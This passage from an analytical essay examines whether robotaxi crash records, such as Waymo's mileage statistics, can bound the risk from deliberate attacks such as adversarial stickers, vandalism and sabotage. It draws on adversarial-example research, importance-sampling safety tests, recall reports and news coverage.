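A low $R_P$ does limit $R_Q$ if the two mixes of scenes are similar enough. Let $K$ be the largest value of $Q(x)/P(x)$, which is the greatest factor by which the attacker makes any scene more common. Then

$$R_Q=\sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,P(x)f(x)\;\le\;K\sum_x P(x)f(x)=K\,R_P .$$

The first step multiplies and divides each term by $P(x)$, which is possible only if $P(x)$ is above zero wherever $Q(x)$ is. The second step replaces every ratio with the largest one, which cannot make the sum smaller because no term is negative.

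Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, proved a family of inequalities that has this one as a limiting case. They wanted to know how a model that works on one kind of data, such as film reviews, would do on another, such as travel reviews. For this sort of change the bound can be useful. Suppose Waymo opened in a new city where no kind of scene was more than five times as common per mile as in its present mix. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could then rise to at most 3.35, which is still below its present human benchmark of 3.77. (Human drivers might also crash more or less often in the new city.)

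A probability cannot exceed one, so the bound is informative only if $K$ is smaller than $1/R_P$, which is about 1.5 million for Waymo's injury crashes. Suppose a certain sticker pattern occurs naturally once per billion miles and an attacker presents it every time. Then $K$ is a billion and the upper bound on the failure probability is 670, which rules out nothing. If the pattern never occurs naturally, $K$ is infinite.

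A better safety record makes the bound informative for larger values of $K$. Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes is about 0.011 per million miles, so for these crashes the bound is informative for $K$ up to about 90 million. That limit is large enough for ordinary changes in traffic or weather, but too small for the sticker.

No proof from the same information could give a tighter bound. Suppose a car either always fails or never fails in any given scene. If every failing scene becomes $r$ times as common, the other scenes must become slightly rarer so that the probabilities still add up to one. No scene is then more than $r$ times as common as before, but the failure rate is exactly $r$ times as high, which is the most the bound allows. Mansour and colleagues use this construction to show that their inequalities are almost as tight as possible. An attacker does something similar by finding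 the failing scenes and making them common.

An attacker who can create any scene in some set $S$ need not settle for a fixed mix. The best choice is the scene with the highest failure probability,

$$\max_{x\in S} f(x).$$

No single scene can contribute more than the whole crash rate, so the rate limits this quantity only through the inequality $f(x)\le R_P/P(x)$. If a fleet meets a scene in one mile out of ten and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of an injury crash in that scene is at most 6.7 in a million. Miles are therefore strong evidence about common scenes. The limit weakens in proportion to the scene's rarity, and disappears if the scene occurs less often than crashes do.

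### A pattern met once in a billion miles

Imagine that the sticker pattern above makes a car fail every time. Since the fleet meets it once per billion miles, it adds at most one failure per billion miles to the crash rate. Over Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, the expected number of encounters is 0.27. The chance of not meeting the pattern at all is

$$e^{-0.2713}\approx 0.76 .$$

Even with no failures of any kind, those miles could not have ruled out this weakness. By the zero-event bound, a fleet would need to drive about three billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering the pattern at least once. A pattern a thousand times rarer would require about three trillion miles.

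If the fleet drives 500,000 miles a day, it would meet the pattern by chance about once in five and a half years. If someone put the pattern on one sign that the fleet passes a hundred times a day, the fleet would meet it about 200,000 times as often. The operator would presumably notice after the first few failures and stop sending cars that way, but would have had no warning from the earlier record.

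The record does limit how common such weaknesses can be in total. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there can be at most 670 distinct patterns that each occur once per billion miles and always cause an injury, even if they account for every crash. But there can be far more patterns that occur less often. A 10 by 10 grid of black or white squares can be filled in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$. If only one design in a billion made the car fail, about $10^{21}$ designs would do so. A fleet could pass signs with random designs for decades and seldom encounter one of them.

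There may also be no such design, and the clean record would look much the same. Someone has to search for failures to tell these cases apart.

### Rare errors in noise imply nearby ones

Even when errors are rare, random tests can sometimes show that some must lie close to a given input. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied image classifiers under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount, drawn from a bell curve, to every pixel value. The curve's standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the typical size of each change.

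Suppose a tester makes many noisy copies of a correctly classified image with $n$ pixel values, and the squared change to each value averages $\sigma^2$. If each pixel value is a coordinate, the straight-line distance from the original to a copy is the square root of the sum of the $n$ squared changes, or about $\sigma\sqrt n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical copy is about $388\sigma$ away.

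Suppose the model misreads a fraction $\mu$ of the copies. The simplest case is a flat boundary, with correctly read images on one side and misread images on the other. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy across it. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. If $\mu$ is one in a billion, the boundary is about six standard deviations from the original. Noise in other directions makes the total change much larger without bringing the copy closer to an error.

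Real boundaries are not flat, but a flat one is the best case for the model. Let $E$ be the set of misread images and $d$ the distance from a noisy copy to the nearest of them. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives

$$\Pr(d\le\varepsilon)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

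whatever the shape of $E$. When $\varepsilon=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)$, or one half. At least half the noisy copies are therefore within that distance of an error. In other words, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. This number is positive because $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is negative when $\mu$ is below one half.

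| Share of noisy copies misread | Median distance to nearest error, at most | Length of the noise, as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $2.3\sigma$ | 167 |
| 1 in a million | $4.8\sigma$ | 82 |
| 1 in a billion | $6.0\sigma$ | 65 |

From the first row to the last, errors become ten million times rarer, but the limit on the distance grows by a factor of only 2.6. A model can therefore have a very low average error rate in noise and still have errors very close to most noisy images. This contrast depends on the number of pixels. Ford and colleagues give the example of a model with a flat boundary that misreads 1% of noisy copies of an image when $\sigma$ is 0.1. Its nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. With three pixel values, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error. With the 3,072 values of a small colour picture, a typical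 copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far as the error.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had earlier linked a model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error, but on a simple synthetic dataset. Ford and colleagues' theorem makes no assumption about the model, and they also took measurements on real models. For each test image, they made 1,000 noisy copies and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error to each. In all five models, the distances were already close to the theoretical limit.

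The theorem concerns noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For a clean image, the same formula is exact only when the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues found that it was still a good guide for most of the networks they tested. One network misclassified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle, where each copy was a distance of about 31.4 from the clean photograph. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the clean photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

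One clear exception was a model for recognising handwritten digits that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. It resisted small chosen changes but classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in heavy noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. So a high error rate in noise does not guarantee that every clean image has an error nearby.

### From a nearby error to a sticker

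The Gaussian-noise result does not show that a physical sticker can reach the nearby error. The shortest route to an error may require tiny changes all over the image, including the sky and the road. With $\sigma$ at a tenth of the full brightness range, a change of length $6\sigma$ spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image would alter each value by about 0.4 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, which nobody could paint onto a street. A sticker can make much larger changes, but only on the sign, so the nearest error may be unlike any image a sticker can produce.

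A crash rate also should not be used as $\mu$ in the formula, because $\mu$ is how often a model misreads single images with artificial Gaussian noise added. The variation in ordinary driving is not Gaussian noise, and most misread images never lead to a crash, so a fleet with one crash per billion miles could have a model that misreads far more than one noisy image in a billion.

The theorem is still relevant to the rare-pattern example because it shows that, in high-dimensional images, an error can be rare under random noise without being far from ordinary scenes, so an attacker may be able to find it. Experiments are needed to determine whether an attacker can trigger the error with paint, tape or light.

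Errors on noisy images are hard to eliminate. Ford and colleagues trained a model on small photographs with added noise until it classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, but its accuracy on new images with the same noise was 77.5%. Training on noisy images made models somewhat harder to attack, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy images, so progress on random inputs is related to progress on chosen ones.

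But a model that is more resistant to chosen changes can do worse in ordinary bad weather. In the heaviest simulated fog, the ordinary model classified 77% of the small photographs correctly, while the adversarially trained model classified only 44% correctly. If a similar trade-off held for a car's perception, a defence that lowered $R_Q$ could raise $R_P$ in a foggy city. A developer who judged the defence by crashes per mile alone would then reject it, even if it worked against attacks. These results come from 2019 image classifiers, so they show that the conflict can arise but not how large it would be in a current vehicle.

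### Hostile tests that recover the natural crash rate

Some safety tests expose cars to hostile traffic on purpose. They might seem to fill the gap that ordinary miles leave, but their designers usually want to measure $R_P$ more cheaply. They make dangerous scenes more common and then correct for having done so. If $T(x)$ is the probability of scene $x$ in the test, then

$$R_P=\sum_x T(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{T(x)}\,f(x)\;\approx\;\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{P(x_i)}{T(x_i)}\,f(x_i),$$

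where the tester draws the $m$ scenes $x_1,\dots,x_m$ from $T$. This method is called importance sampling. In practice the tester replaces $f(x_i)$ with one if the car crashed in test $i$ and zero if it did not. The estimate is correct on average as long as every scene in which the car could naturally crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one natural drive in 100,000, and the tester makes this happen on one test drive in ten. Each test drive with a cut-in gets a weight of $10^{-5}/10^{-1} = 10^{-4}$. In 1,000 test drives there are about 100 cut-ins. If the self-driving car crashes in 20 of them, the estimated natural rate of such crashes is $20 \times 10^{-4}/1{,}000$, or two per million drives. Natural driving would produce one such crash every 500,000 drives, on average.

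In 2021, Feng and colleagues tested two simulated automated cars on a motorway. They modelled the surrounding traffic's normal behaviour on recorded drives in Michigan, counting how often drivers in each situation changed lanes or chose each of 31 levels of acceleration or braking. Multiplying these frequencies over the steps of a drive gives its natural probability. At selected moments, the researchers made one nearby vehicle more likely to make a dangerous move. This changed less than 2% of the manoeuvres around the car, but it reduced the number of tests needed to measure the crash rate by a factor of about 500 for the first car and 6,000 for the second.

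Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when the other vehicles should make hostile moves. In simulation, the car crashed in about one in 310 hostile drives, compared with one in 6.3 million natural ones. Once the hostile drives were weighted to reflect natural traffic, the two crash rates agreed to within the precision of the test, as did the rates for each type of crash. The team also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and estimated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

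This method improves on waiting for rare crashes, and it can expose a poor system quickly. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a recent version of Autoware, the open-source driving system, in a simulated town and estimated 3,010 crashes per million miles, about a thousand times the human rate.

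The weighting, however, corrects for the hostile driving in the test. If a car crashes in a scene that is common in the test but almost never occurs in ordinary driving, the crash receives almost no weight. That is correct for estimating $R_P$, but a low weighted rate, like a low crash rate from ordinary miles, does not bound $R_Q$. The unweighted rate does not measure $R_Q$ either, because it depends on how often the testers chose to create danger, and because their hostile drivers make manoeuvres that real drivers also make. The individual crashes are still useful because they show developers which situations their car handles badly.

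### The missing probability of a designed pattern

To include a sticker attack in such a test, the tester would need $P(x)$, the natural probability of a scene with that sticker. Testers can estimate this probability for lane changes by counting them, because thousands of drivers make them and their habits change slowly. No comparable counts exist for a newly designed sticker pattern.

A large dataset without the pattern would leave its frequency very uncertain. The Michigan programme that supplied some of the 2021 team's data covered 34.9 million miles of driving. Suppose observers had checked every sign on those miles and never seen the pattern. By the zero-event bound, its frequency could be anything from zero to about one in 12 million miles. If the pattern always caused a crash, it could add between zero and 0.09 crashes per million miles to the natural crash rate. The upper figure is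 eight times Waymo's whole rate of serious-injury crashes. The test would show that the pattern was dangerous, but the weighted result would depend almost entirely on a guess about its frequency.

It is also unclear what should count as the same pattern. An exact arrangement of stickers, specified to the millimetre, has almost no chance of occurring naturally. Stop signs with stickers on them are common in many cities, but most of those stickers are harmless. A tester who assigns the designed pattern the frequency of all stickered signs will greatly overstate the natural danger, while one who uses the frequency of the exact arrangement will give the attack almost no weight in the estimate. The problem is milder for cut-ins, because two cut-ins with nearly the same speeds and distances are likely to have similar outcomes, whereas two sticker patterns that look alike to a person can have opposite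 effects on a model.

The attacker's choice also depends on the car. Other drivers don't base their lane changes on a neural network's weaknesses, so $P$ stays roughly the same when a company updates its software. But an attacker who learns that an update has blocked one pattern can look for another. $Q$ then changes along with $f$, and a frequency measured before the update may no longer apply.

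Researchers have assigned natural probabilities to some rare causes of crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated drivers a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, and adjusted the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes matched recorded ones. Their simulation of ordinary traffic produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This works for human error because police record large numbers of the resulting crashes. There is no similar record of sticker attacks to use for adjusting a simulation.

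These tests also mostly leave out perception. Liu and colleagues ask how a car behaves when its systems work properly and it has detected the other vehicles. The 2023 tests mainly varied road layouts and moving vehicles. In 2021, Feng and colleagues acknowledged that perception tests were missing and suggested adding them by finding a small set of variables that make perception difficult. That seems feasible for fog or low sun, because weather records can show how often they occur, but designed patterns would still lack a natural probability.

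### If attacks are already part of the mix

Defenders of crash rates can reply that the contrast between $P$ and $Q$ is artificial. If people put stickers on signs or shine lasers at cars in the cities where the fleet drives, $P$ already includes those scenes, and the crash count includes any resulting crashes. On this view, a weakness that nobody exploits causes no injuries, and a passenger deciding whether to take a robotaxi should care about the overall risk, whatever its causes.

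The mathematics supports part of this reply. Let $P_0$ be the mix of scenes without attacks, and let $a$ be the attack frequency, as before. Treating each attempted attack as affecting one mile,

$$P=(1-a)P_0+aQ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad R_P\ge a\,R_Q\quad\text{and}\quad R_Q\le\frac{R_P}{a}.$$

This is the density-ratio bound again, with $K$ now at most $1/a$, so it is informative if attacks are frequent enough. With Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, one attack every 100,000 miles would mean that at most 6.7% of attacks caused an injury crash. One attack per million miles would raise the limit to 67%, and at one per ten million miles the limit would exceed 100% and rule out nothing. For serious injuries, the limit at one attack per million miles would be about 1.1%.

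These limits apply only to the kinds of attack the fleet has encountered, in the same proportions. Calculating them also requires a value for $a$, which the crash rate does not provide. The strength of the reply therefore depends on the number and kinds of attacks in the recorded miles.

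## What recorded miles do say about deliberate attacks

Waymo has to report serious crashes whatever their cause, so if an attack on one of its cars had badly hurt someone, the crash should be in the record. The record therefore puts a low upper limit on the harm attacks have done so far. It is a much weaker guide to future harm, because how often attacks happen depends on what people decide to do.

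### A limit on past harm

Let $r_0$ be the rate of serious crashes per mile without attacks. Let $a$ be the attack frequency, as before, and $c$ the chance that one attempted attack causes a serious crash. The total rate is then

$$R=r_0+a\,c .$$

Suppose that none of the serious crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles came from an attack. By the zero-event bound,

$$a\,c<\frac{\ln 20}{271.3\text{ million}}\approx 1.1\text{ per 100 million miles}$$

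at 95% confidence. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 21 per 100 million miles, so attacks of every kind together have probably added at most about a twentieth of the human rate. No laboratory experiment could have shown this.

The bound applies only to the product of $a$ and $c$. If people had attacked the cars once every 100,000 miles, about 2,700 times in all, without seriously hurting anyone, the chance of a serious crash per attack would be below about 0.11%. The cars would have proved robust against whatever those people tried. If nobody had attacked the cars, the bound on $ac$ would be the same, but $c$ could be anything up to 100%. We would therefore forecast very different results in the two cases if attacks became common.

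Even if past harm from attacks were at the upper limit, it would have to grow about eighteenfold before Waymo's total rate reached the human benchmark. That margin is comfortable if attack frequency changes slowly. But if no attacks have happened yet, there is no past frequency to multiply, and the margin doesn't show how much harm a new attacker could do.

The bound also assumes that someone would have recognised an attack as the cause of a crash, that future conditions will resemble past ones, and that attacks cause crashes independently of each other.

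### Attacks that look like ordinary crashes

Waymo has had only three serious crashes, so the assumption about recognition makes only a limited difference for them. If all three were caused by attacks that nobody recognised, the upper limit would rise to 2.9 per 100 million miles, about a seventh of the human benchmark.

Attacks could more easily go unnoticed among less serious crashes. Waymo lists 88 front-to-rear collisions among its roughly 183 injury crashes. An appearing attack that made a car brake for an object that wasn't there would tend to cause this kind of collision, and investigators might well blame the driver behind.

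*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review of crash reports by Understanding AI, covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. One driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose. According to Waymo's report, an SUV cut in front of the car, reversed into it, pulled forward and reversed into it again. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. At exactly 100 million miles, one such crash is compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 per 100 million miles.

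An earlier Understanding AI article, *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, reviewed 45 crashes from February to August 2025. Neither that review nor the publication's later one describes a crash caused by an altered sign, a projected image or a false sensor signal.

That is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened on a public road. Both reviews would miss an attack that caused no injury and set off no airbag, and both rely on descriptions that Waymo wrote. In two of the 78 crashes, the car may have stopped for no good reason before another vehicle hit it. In one, the software had detected a possible emergency vehicle that may not have existed. In the other, the car began to move, then stopped and switched on its hazard lights, and Waymo didn't explain why. Ordinary software errors are by far the most likely cause, but a successful appearing attack could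 produce the same description.

Waymo's published crash rate would also leave out some crashes caused by attacks. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just beyond the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver tried to go around it and collided with a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Because nothing touched the Waymo, the company's criteria exclude the crash from the comparison with human drivers. The same crash would also have been excluded if a false obstacle had made the car stop there.

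### What people have done to robotaxis

The best-documented interference with robotaxis has been crude. In 2023 an anonymous San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. NPR's *Armed with traffic cones, protesters are immobilizing driverless cars* describes how a car would flash its orange lights and stay where it was, typically until someone removed the cone. Within a few months the group had done this dozens of times, to cars belonging to Waymo and its main rival at the time, Cruise, a General Motors company. The software was cautious about driving with an object on the bonnet, so the cone did not necessarily deceive the cars' perception.

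The group's timing shows that attack frequency can change quickly even when the cars are no easier to stop. Its members started before California regulators voted on whether to let the two companies carry paying passengers at all hours, a decision that gave people a reason to stop the cars. They also posted a TikTok video that showed others the method, according to Taylor (2023), in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*. An organiser told NPR that the group thought a common traffic cone disabling such an expensive car was a funny image that could capture people's attention.

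Later incidents were more destructive. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) reports that people burned five Waymos in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids in June 2025. A company spokesman told Fortune (2025) that passengers had left the cars before the attacks and that no riders or employees were hurt. Waymo told 404 Media (2025) that it had temporarily stopped its cars from driving into the downtown area. An advantage of central control is that one decision can keep a whole fleet out of a dangerous district.

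In May 2026, two vandals attacked a Waymo in San Francisco while a man sat in the front passenger seat. He told the San Francisco Chronicle that he was trapped for about ten minutes as they shattered the windscreen, and that he could neither sound the horn nor persuade customer service to move the car. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes this attack and the case of a man whom prosecutors charged in 2025 over four incidents of vandalism. Police in Los Angeles arrested a man in July 2026 after an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to MyNewsLA's *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026).

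A case in Denver shows how much one person can affect the frequency of attacks. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* reports that police believe a single man has thrown eggs at Waymos about 30 times since the service opened there in September 2026. He reportedly blocked the cars first with his Toyota and traffic cones. Waymo has had to take cars out of service and says that cleaning costs up to $2,000. The district attorney's office said it did not believe a crime had taken place, because there was no damage, but officials are still investigating. *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (Police1, 2026) adds that the man's car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride-hailing company. A commercial motive is therefore possible, but the registration is not evidence that he had one.

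Waymo's whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or about 48 million in the twelve weeks, at most, between the launch and the police report. One man's egg attacks therefore amounted to at least 0.6 incidents per million fleet miles, close to the fleet's injury-crash rate of 0.67 per million. Because one person can change the rate of attacks this much, past frequency is a poor forecast of future attacks.

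These cases show that people are willing to interfere with robotaxis, sometimes repeatedly and for publicity, but not that anyone has tried to fool the perception software. They mostly caused delay, damage and fear rather than crashes, so this kind of interference appears to carry a low chance of serious injury per incident. Someone trying to cause a crash could have a much higher success rate, because they could choose a fast road, a blind bend or a busy evening.

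If conditions have changed recently, the older miles are also less relevant. Waymo's total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026, according to an earlier version of its data page, to 271.3 million at the end of June. If only those three months were a fair guide to the future, and no attack caused a serious crash during them, the upper limit would be 5.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the limit from the full record.

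### Failures shared across a fleet

The zero-event bound treats each mile as a separate trial. That is reasonable for human drivers, because one driver's mistake does not make the next driver much more likely to repeat it. But cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake in the same place.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) describes two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo predicted the pickup's movement wrongly and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. All 444 vehicles in the recall had the flaw. Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January.

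A shared weakness now affects many more cars. In *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, Miller (2026) reports that a June 2026 recall covered almost 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The tow-truck recall covered about one-ninth as many vehicles.

Fleets can also stop together. On 4 July 2026, Waymos stopped in traffic lanes in San Francisco as crowds gathered for the fireworks, and the mayor complained that they had blocked key streets. In April, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. Neither account attributes the stoppage to an attack, but an attacker who found an input with a similar effect could wait to use it until a night when the streets were full.

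The bound has to allow for this kind of clustering. Suppose attacks come in campaigns, such as a patch that stays on one road until someone removes it. Let $m$ be the average number of serious crashes in a campaign that causes at least one. If none of the serious crashes in $N$ miles came from an attack, such campaigns began less than 1.1 times per 100 million miles, but each could have caused several crashes. The limit on total harm is therefore

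$$a\,c<\frac{m\ln 20}{N}.$$

With $m=5$, it is 5.5 per 100 million miles, about a quarter of the human benchmark. The value of $m$ depends mainly on how soon the operator notices the problem and stops sending cars past it.

### A hypothetical patch on a busy street

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the fleet's mileage and crash rates. Suppose someone puts a patch on a street that 200 of the fleet's cars pass each day. It makes 5% of them act dangerously, for instance by swerving towards oncoming traffic, and 2% of those dangerous actions seriously injure someone. The patch then causes

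$$200\times0.05\times0.02=0.2\text{ serious crashes a day}.$$

The patch would cause one serious crash every five days. Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 557,000 a day, so the patch would add 0.36 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 0.21. While the patch stayed in place, the whole fleet would therefore have a worse rate than human drivers because of a few metres of road in one city. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars prevent about one serious crash every eight days, which is fewer than the patch would cause.

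If someone removes the patch after five days, the expected number of extra serious crashes is one. At the same daily mileage, the fleet would drive about 203 million miles in a year. Without the patch, it would have about two serious crashes over that distance, compared with about 43 for human drivers. One more crash would lower the yearly reduction relative to human drivers from about 95% to about 92%. There is a 37% chance that the patch would cause no serious crash in those five days, in which case the count of serious crashes would not show any effect from the patch.

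The effect over a year depends heavily on how long each patch stays in place.

| Time until removal | Expected serious crashes | Added to the yearly rate, per million miles | Patches a year that would bring the fleet to the human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.2 | 0.001 | about 200 |
| 5 days | 1 | 0.005 | about 40 |
| 30 days | 6 | 0.030 | about 7 |

A yearly crash rate can therefore stay very low even if one place was extremely dangerous for a few days. The yearly figure is still accurate, because one extra injury adds little to the year's total. But it stays low only if operators keep finding patches quickly, and the crash rate alone does not show whether they can.

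### How soon an operator could notice

In this example, ten cars a day act dangerously. If traffic is even over the day, the first dangerous action happens after about two and a half hours on average, and the first serious crash after about five days. An operator that waited for a serious crash would let about 50 dangerous actions happen first. An operator that closed the street to its cars after the third dangerous action would expect only $3\times0.02=0.06$ serious crashes. The expected harm depends on how many dangerous actions happen before the operator responds, however busy the street is.

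A robotaxi company can collect data from every car, so three unexplained swerves at one spot in a day would stand out if the company compared them. Human drivers who swerved there would probably tell nobody. But a car that fails to detect a stop sign may not record an error, so the company would need another source, such as its map, to notice the failure. An attacker could also use a projector for only a few minutes at a time, which would leave fewer failures to compare.

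Removing a patch also leaves the weakness in the software. Justin Gilmer and four other researchers explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a defender has a significant advantage when the attacker has to commit to a method first, because the defender can train a new model on examples of that method. The advantage disappears if the attacker can study the new model and design another pattern. A quick response limits the harm from each patch but does not guarantee that the next one will fail.

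Outsiders would find it hard to judge how quickly a company responds, because companies do not have to report dangerous actions that end without a crash. The ten swerves a day in this example might never become public.

### Simpler sabotage

Someone who wanted to cause a crash might not bother with a pattern, since knocking over a stop sign is easier. Gilmer's team proposes judging an attack by how easy it is as well as how well it works. A fallen sign works from every angle, in any light, and whatever software the car runs. If would-be attackers reason this way, attacks with patterns will stay rare even if the patterns work.

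A crash in Florida shows how dangerous a missing sign can be for human drivers. On 7 February 1996, three 18-year-olds drove into a junction in Hillsborough County without stopping, and a lorry hit their car and killed them. The stop sign was lying beside the road. A jury convicted three other young people of manslaughter the following year. They admitted stealing many other road signs but denied touching that one. The Los Angeles Times (1997) described it as probably the first American case in which vandalising a traffic sign had led to a multiple manslaughter conviction.

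The case does not prove sabotage, however. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, one witness testified that he saw a lorry reversing towards the sign the day before the crash, and found the sign on the ground when he returned from lunch. Others later testified that it had been down for days. An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in 2001 because of the prosecution's improper remarks, and prosecutors then dropped the charges. Whatever brought the sign down, apparently nobody put it back for more than a day.

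The Florida case supports the argument that simple methods can kill, and it weakens the idea that people would quickly notice and repair crude sabotage. It also suggests that signs may go missing because of theft or accidents, without anyone intending a crash. According to The Spokesman-Review, the judge said at the trio's sentencing that he did not believe they had meant to kill anyone.

One reply is that patterns can do harm on a larger scale, though this argument is stronger for software shared by thousands of identical robotaxis than for ordinary traffic. Once someone has designed a pattern that works on a particular fleet, other people can print copies without understanding how it works, and each copy could affect every passing car with the same software. This could make attacks much more frequent, as the video may have done for traffic cones. But someone still has to put up each copy,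 and removing signs can be quick too. The Florida defendants admitted taking about 20 in one night. Wang and colleagues also found in tests on commercial vehicles that patterns seldom transfer between makes of car, whereas a missing sign affects everyone who needs it.

Another reply is that a pattern can pass for graffiti or a road repair. Gilmer's team accepts that a less noticeable change can be easier for an attacker to deny and can go undetected for longer. In the patch example, a patch that lasts 30 days instead of five raises the expected number of serious crashes from one to six. But the most reliable printed patterns have generally been large and visible.

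The most important difference between a pattern and a knocked-over sign is that the pattern can affect automated cars while leaving human drivers alone. Human drivers then have no reason to complain about the altered sign, which removes one source of early warning. An attacker can also target one company without endangering everyone on the road. This limits the harm, though, because robotaxis are a small share of the traffic on most streets. Someone with a grievance against a robotaxi company might prefer the pattern, but removing the sign would be more effective for someone who wanted to hurt as many people as possible.

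### Comparing human and automated drivers

A fair comparison between automated cars under attack and human drivers has to include attacks on the human drivers too. People can miss a junction when its sign is down, as in Florida, and Gilmer's team notes that camouflage, unusual lighting, smoke and mirrors can all deceive human vision. The human benchmark includes some of the resulting crashes, although official statistics may leave out those caused on purpose.

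Whether a robotaxi or a human driver does better also depends on the attack. If someone removes a stop sign, a robotaxi whose map already includes it may do better than a human driver who has never been there before. The human will do better against a pattern that only a neural network misreads. A cone on the bonnet can immobilise a robotaxi until someone removes it, whereas a taxi driver can get out and move it. But attackers can rob or injure a taxi driver, while an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to hurt. To combine these cases into one comparison, an analyst would need to know how often each kind of attack occurs, which crash rates do not show.

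Human drivers also differ from one another, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. That makes a single trick less dangerous, but other drivers learn slowly from each crash, if at all. In an automated fleet, the same input may fool many cars before anyone notices, but a software update can then correct all of them.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 0.20 per million miles below the human benchmark, or about 40 fewer crashes a year at its mid-2026 mileage. For the fleet to do worse than human drivers on the same streets, new attacks would have to cause at least that many extra serious crashes in a year, beyond any increase among those drivers. That would take a sustained campaign or a very slow response, and nothing in the public record so far comes close to it.

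The margin does not apply to other companies. Tesla's 10 million autonomous miles, for example, are too few to show that attacks add fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have in total.

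## What evidence can support a claim of safety under attack

A claim that a vehicle is safe under attack should specify the attacker, what they can change, how much effort they can spend, and which outcome the claim rules out. For example, an attacker might have $5,000, a month and no access to the fleet's software, and be able to cover up to a quarter of a stop sign with printed patterns. A company could claim that this attacker cannot make its cars run the sign on more than one approach in a hundred. Testers could try to disprove that claim, but a claim that the cars "resist tampering" is too vague to test.

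### Measuring effort instead of miles

Engineers usually describe reliability by how long a system runs before it fails. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, pointed out that this works badly for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed replacing time with the effort $E$ that an attacker spends before the first success. The security function is then

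$$R(e)=P(E>e),$$

the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends effort $e$. Effort covers money, time, skill and experience. It also includes work done in advance on a different system, such as practising on a similar car. A bribe counts too, although paying it takes almost no time.

This separates the vehicle's resistance from the behaviour of the people around it. To work out the number of breaches per year, an owner needs both $R(e)$ and the effort attackers spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues dealt only with $R(e)$, partly because attackers' effort is hard to find out and varies by setting.

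If every unit of effort had the same chance of success, $R(e)$ would equal $e^{-\lambda e}$, and the zero-event bound would apply to effort as it does to miles. A team that tried for 60 days and never made a car run a stop sign would have shown, at 95% confidence, that $\lambda$ is below 0.05 successes per day, so a success would take at least 20 days on average.

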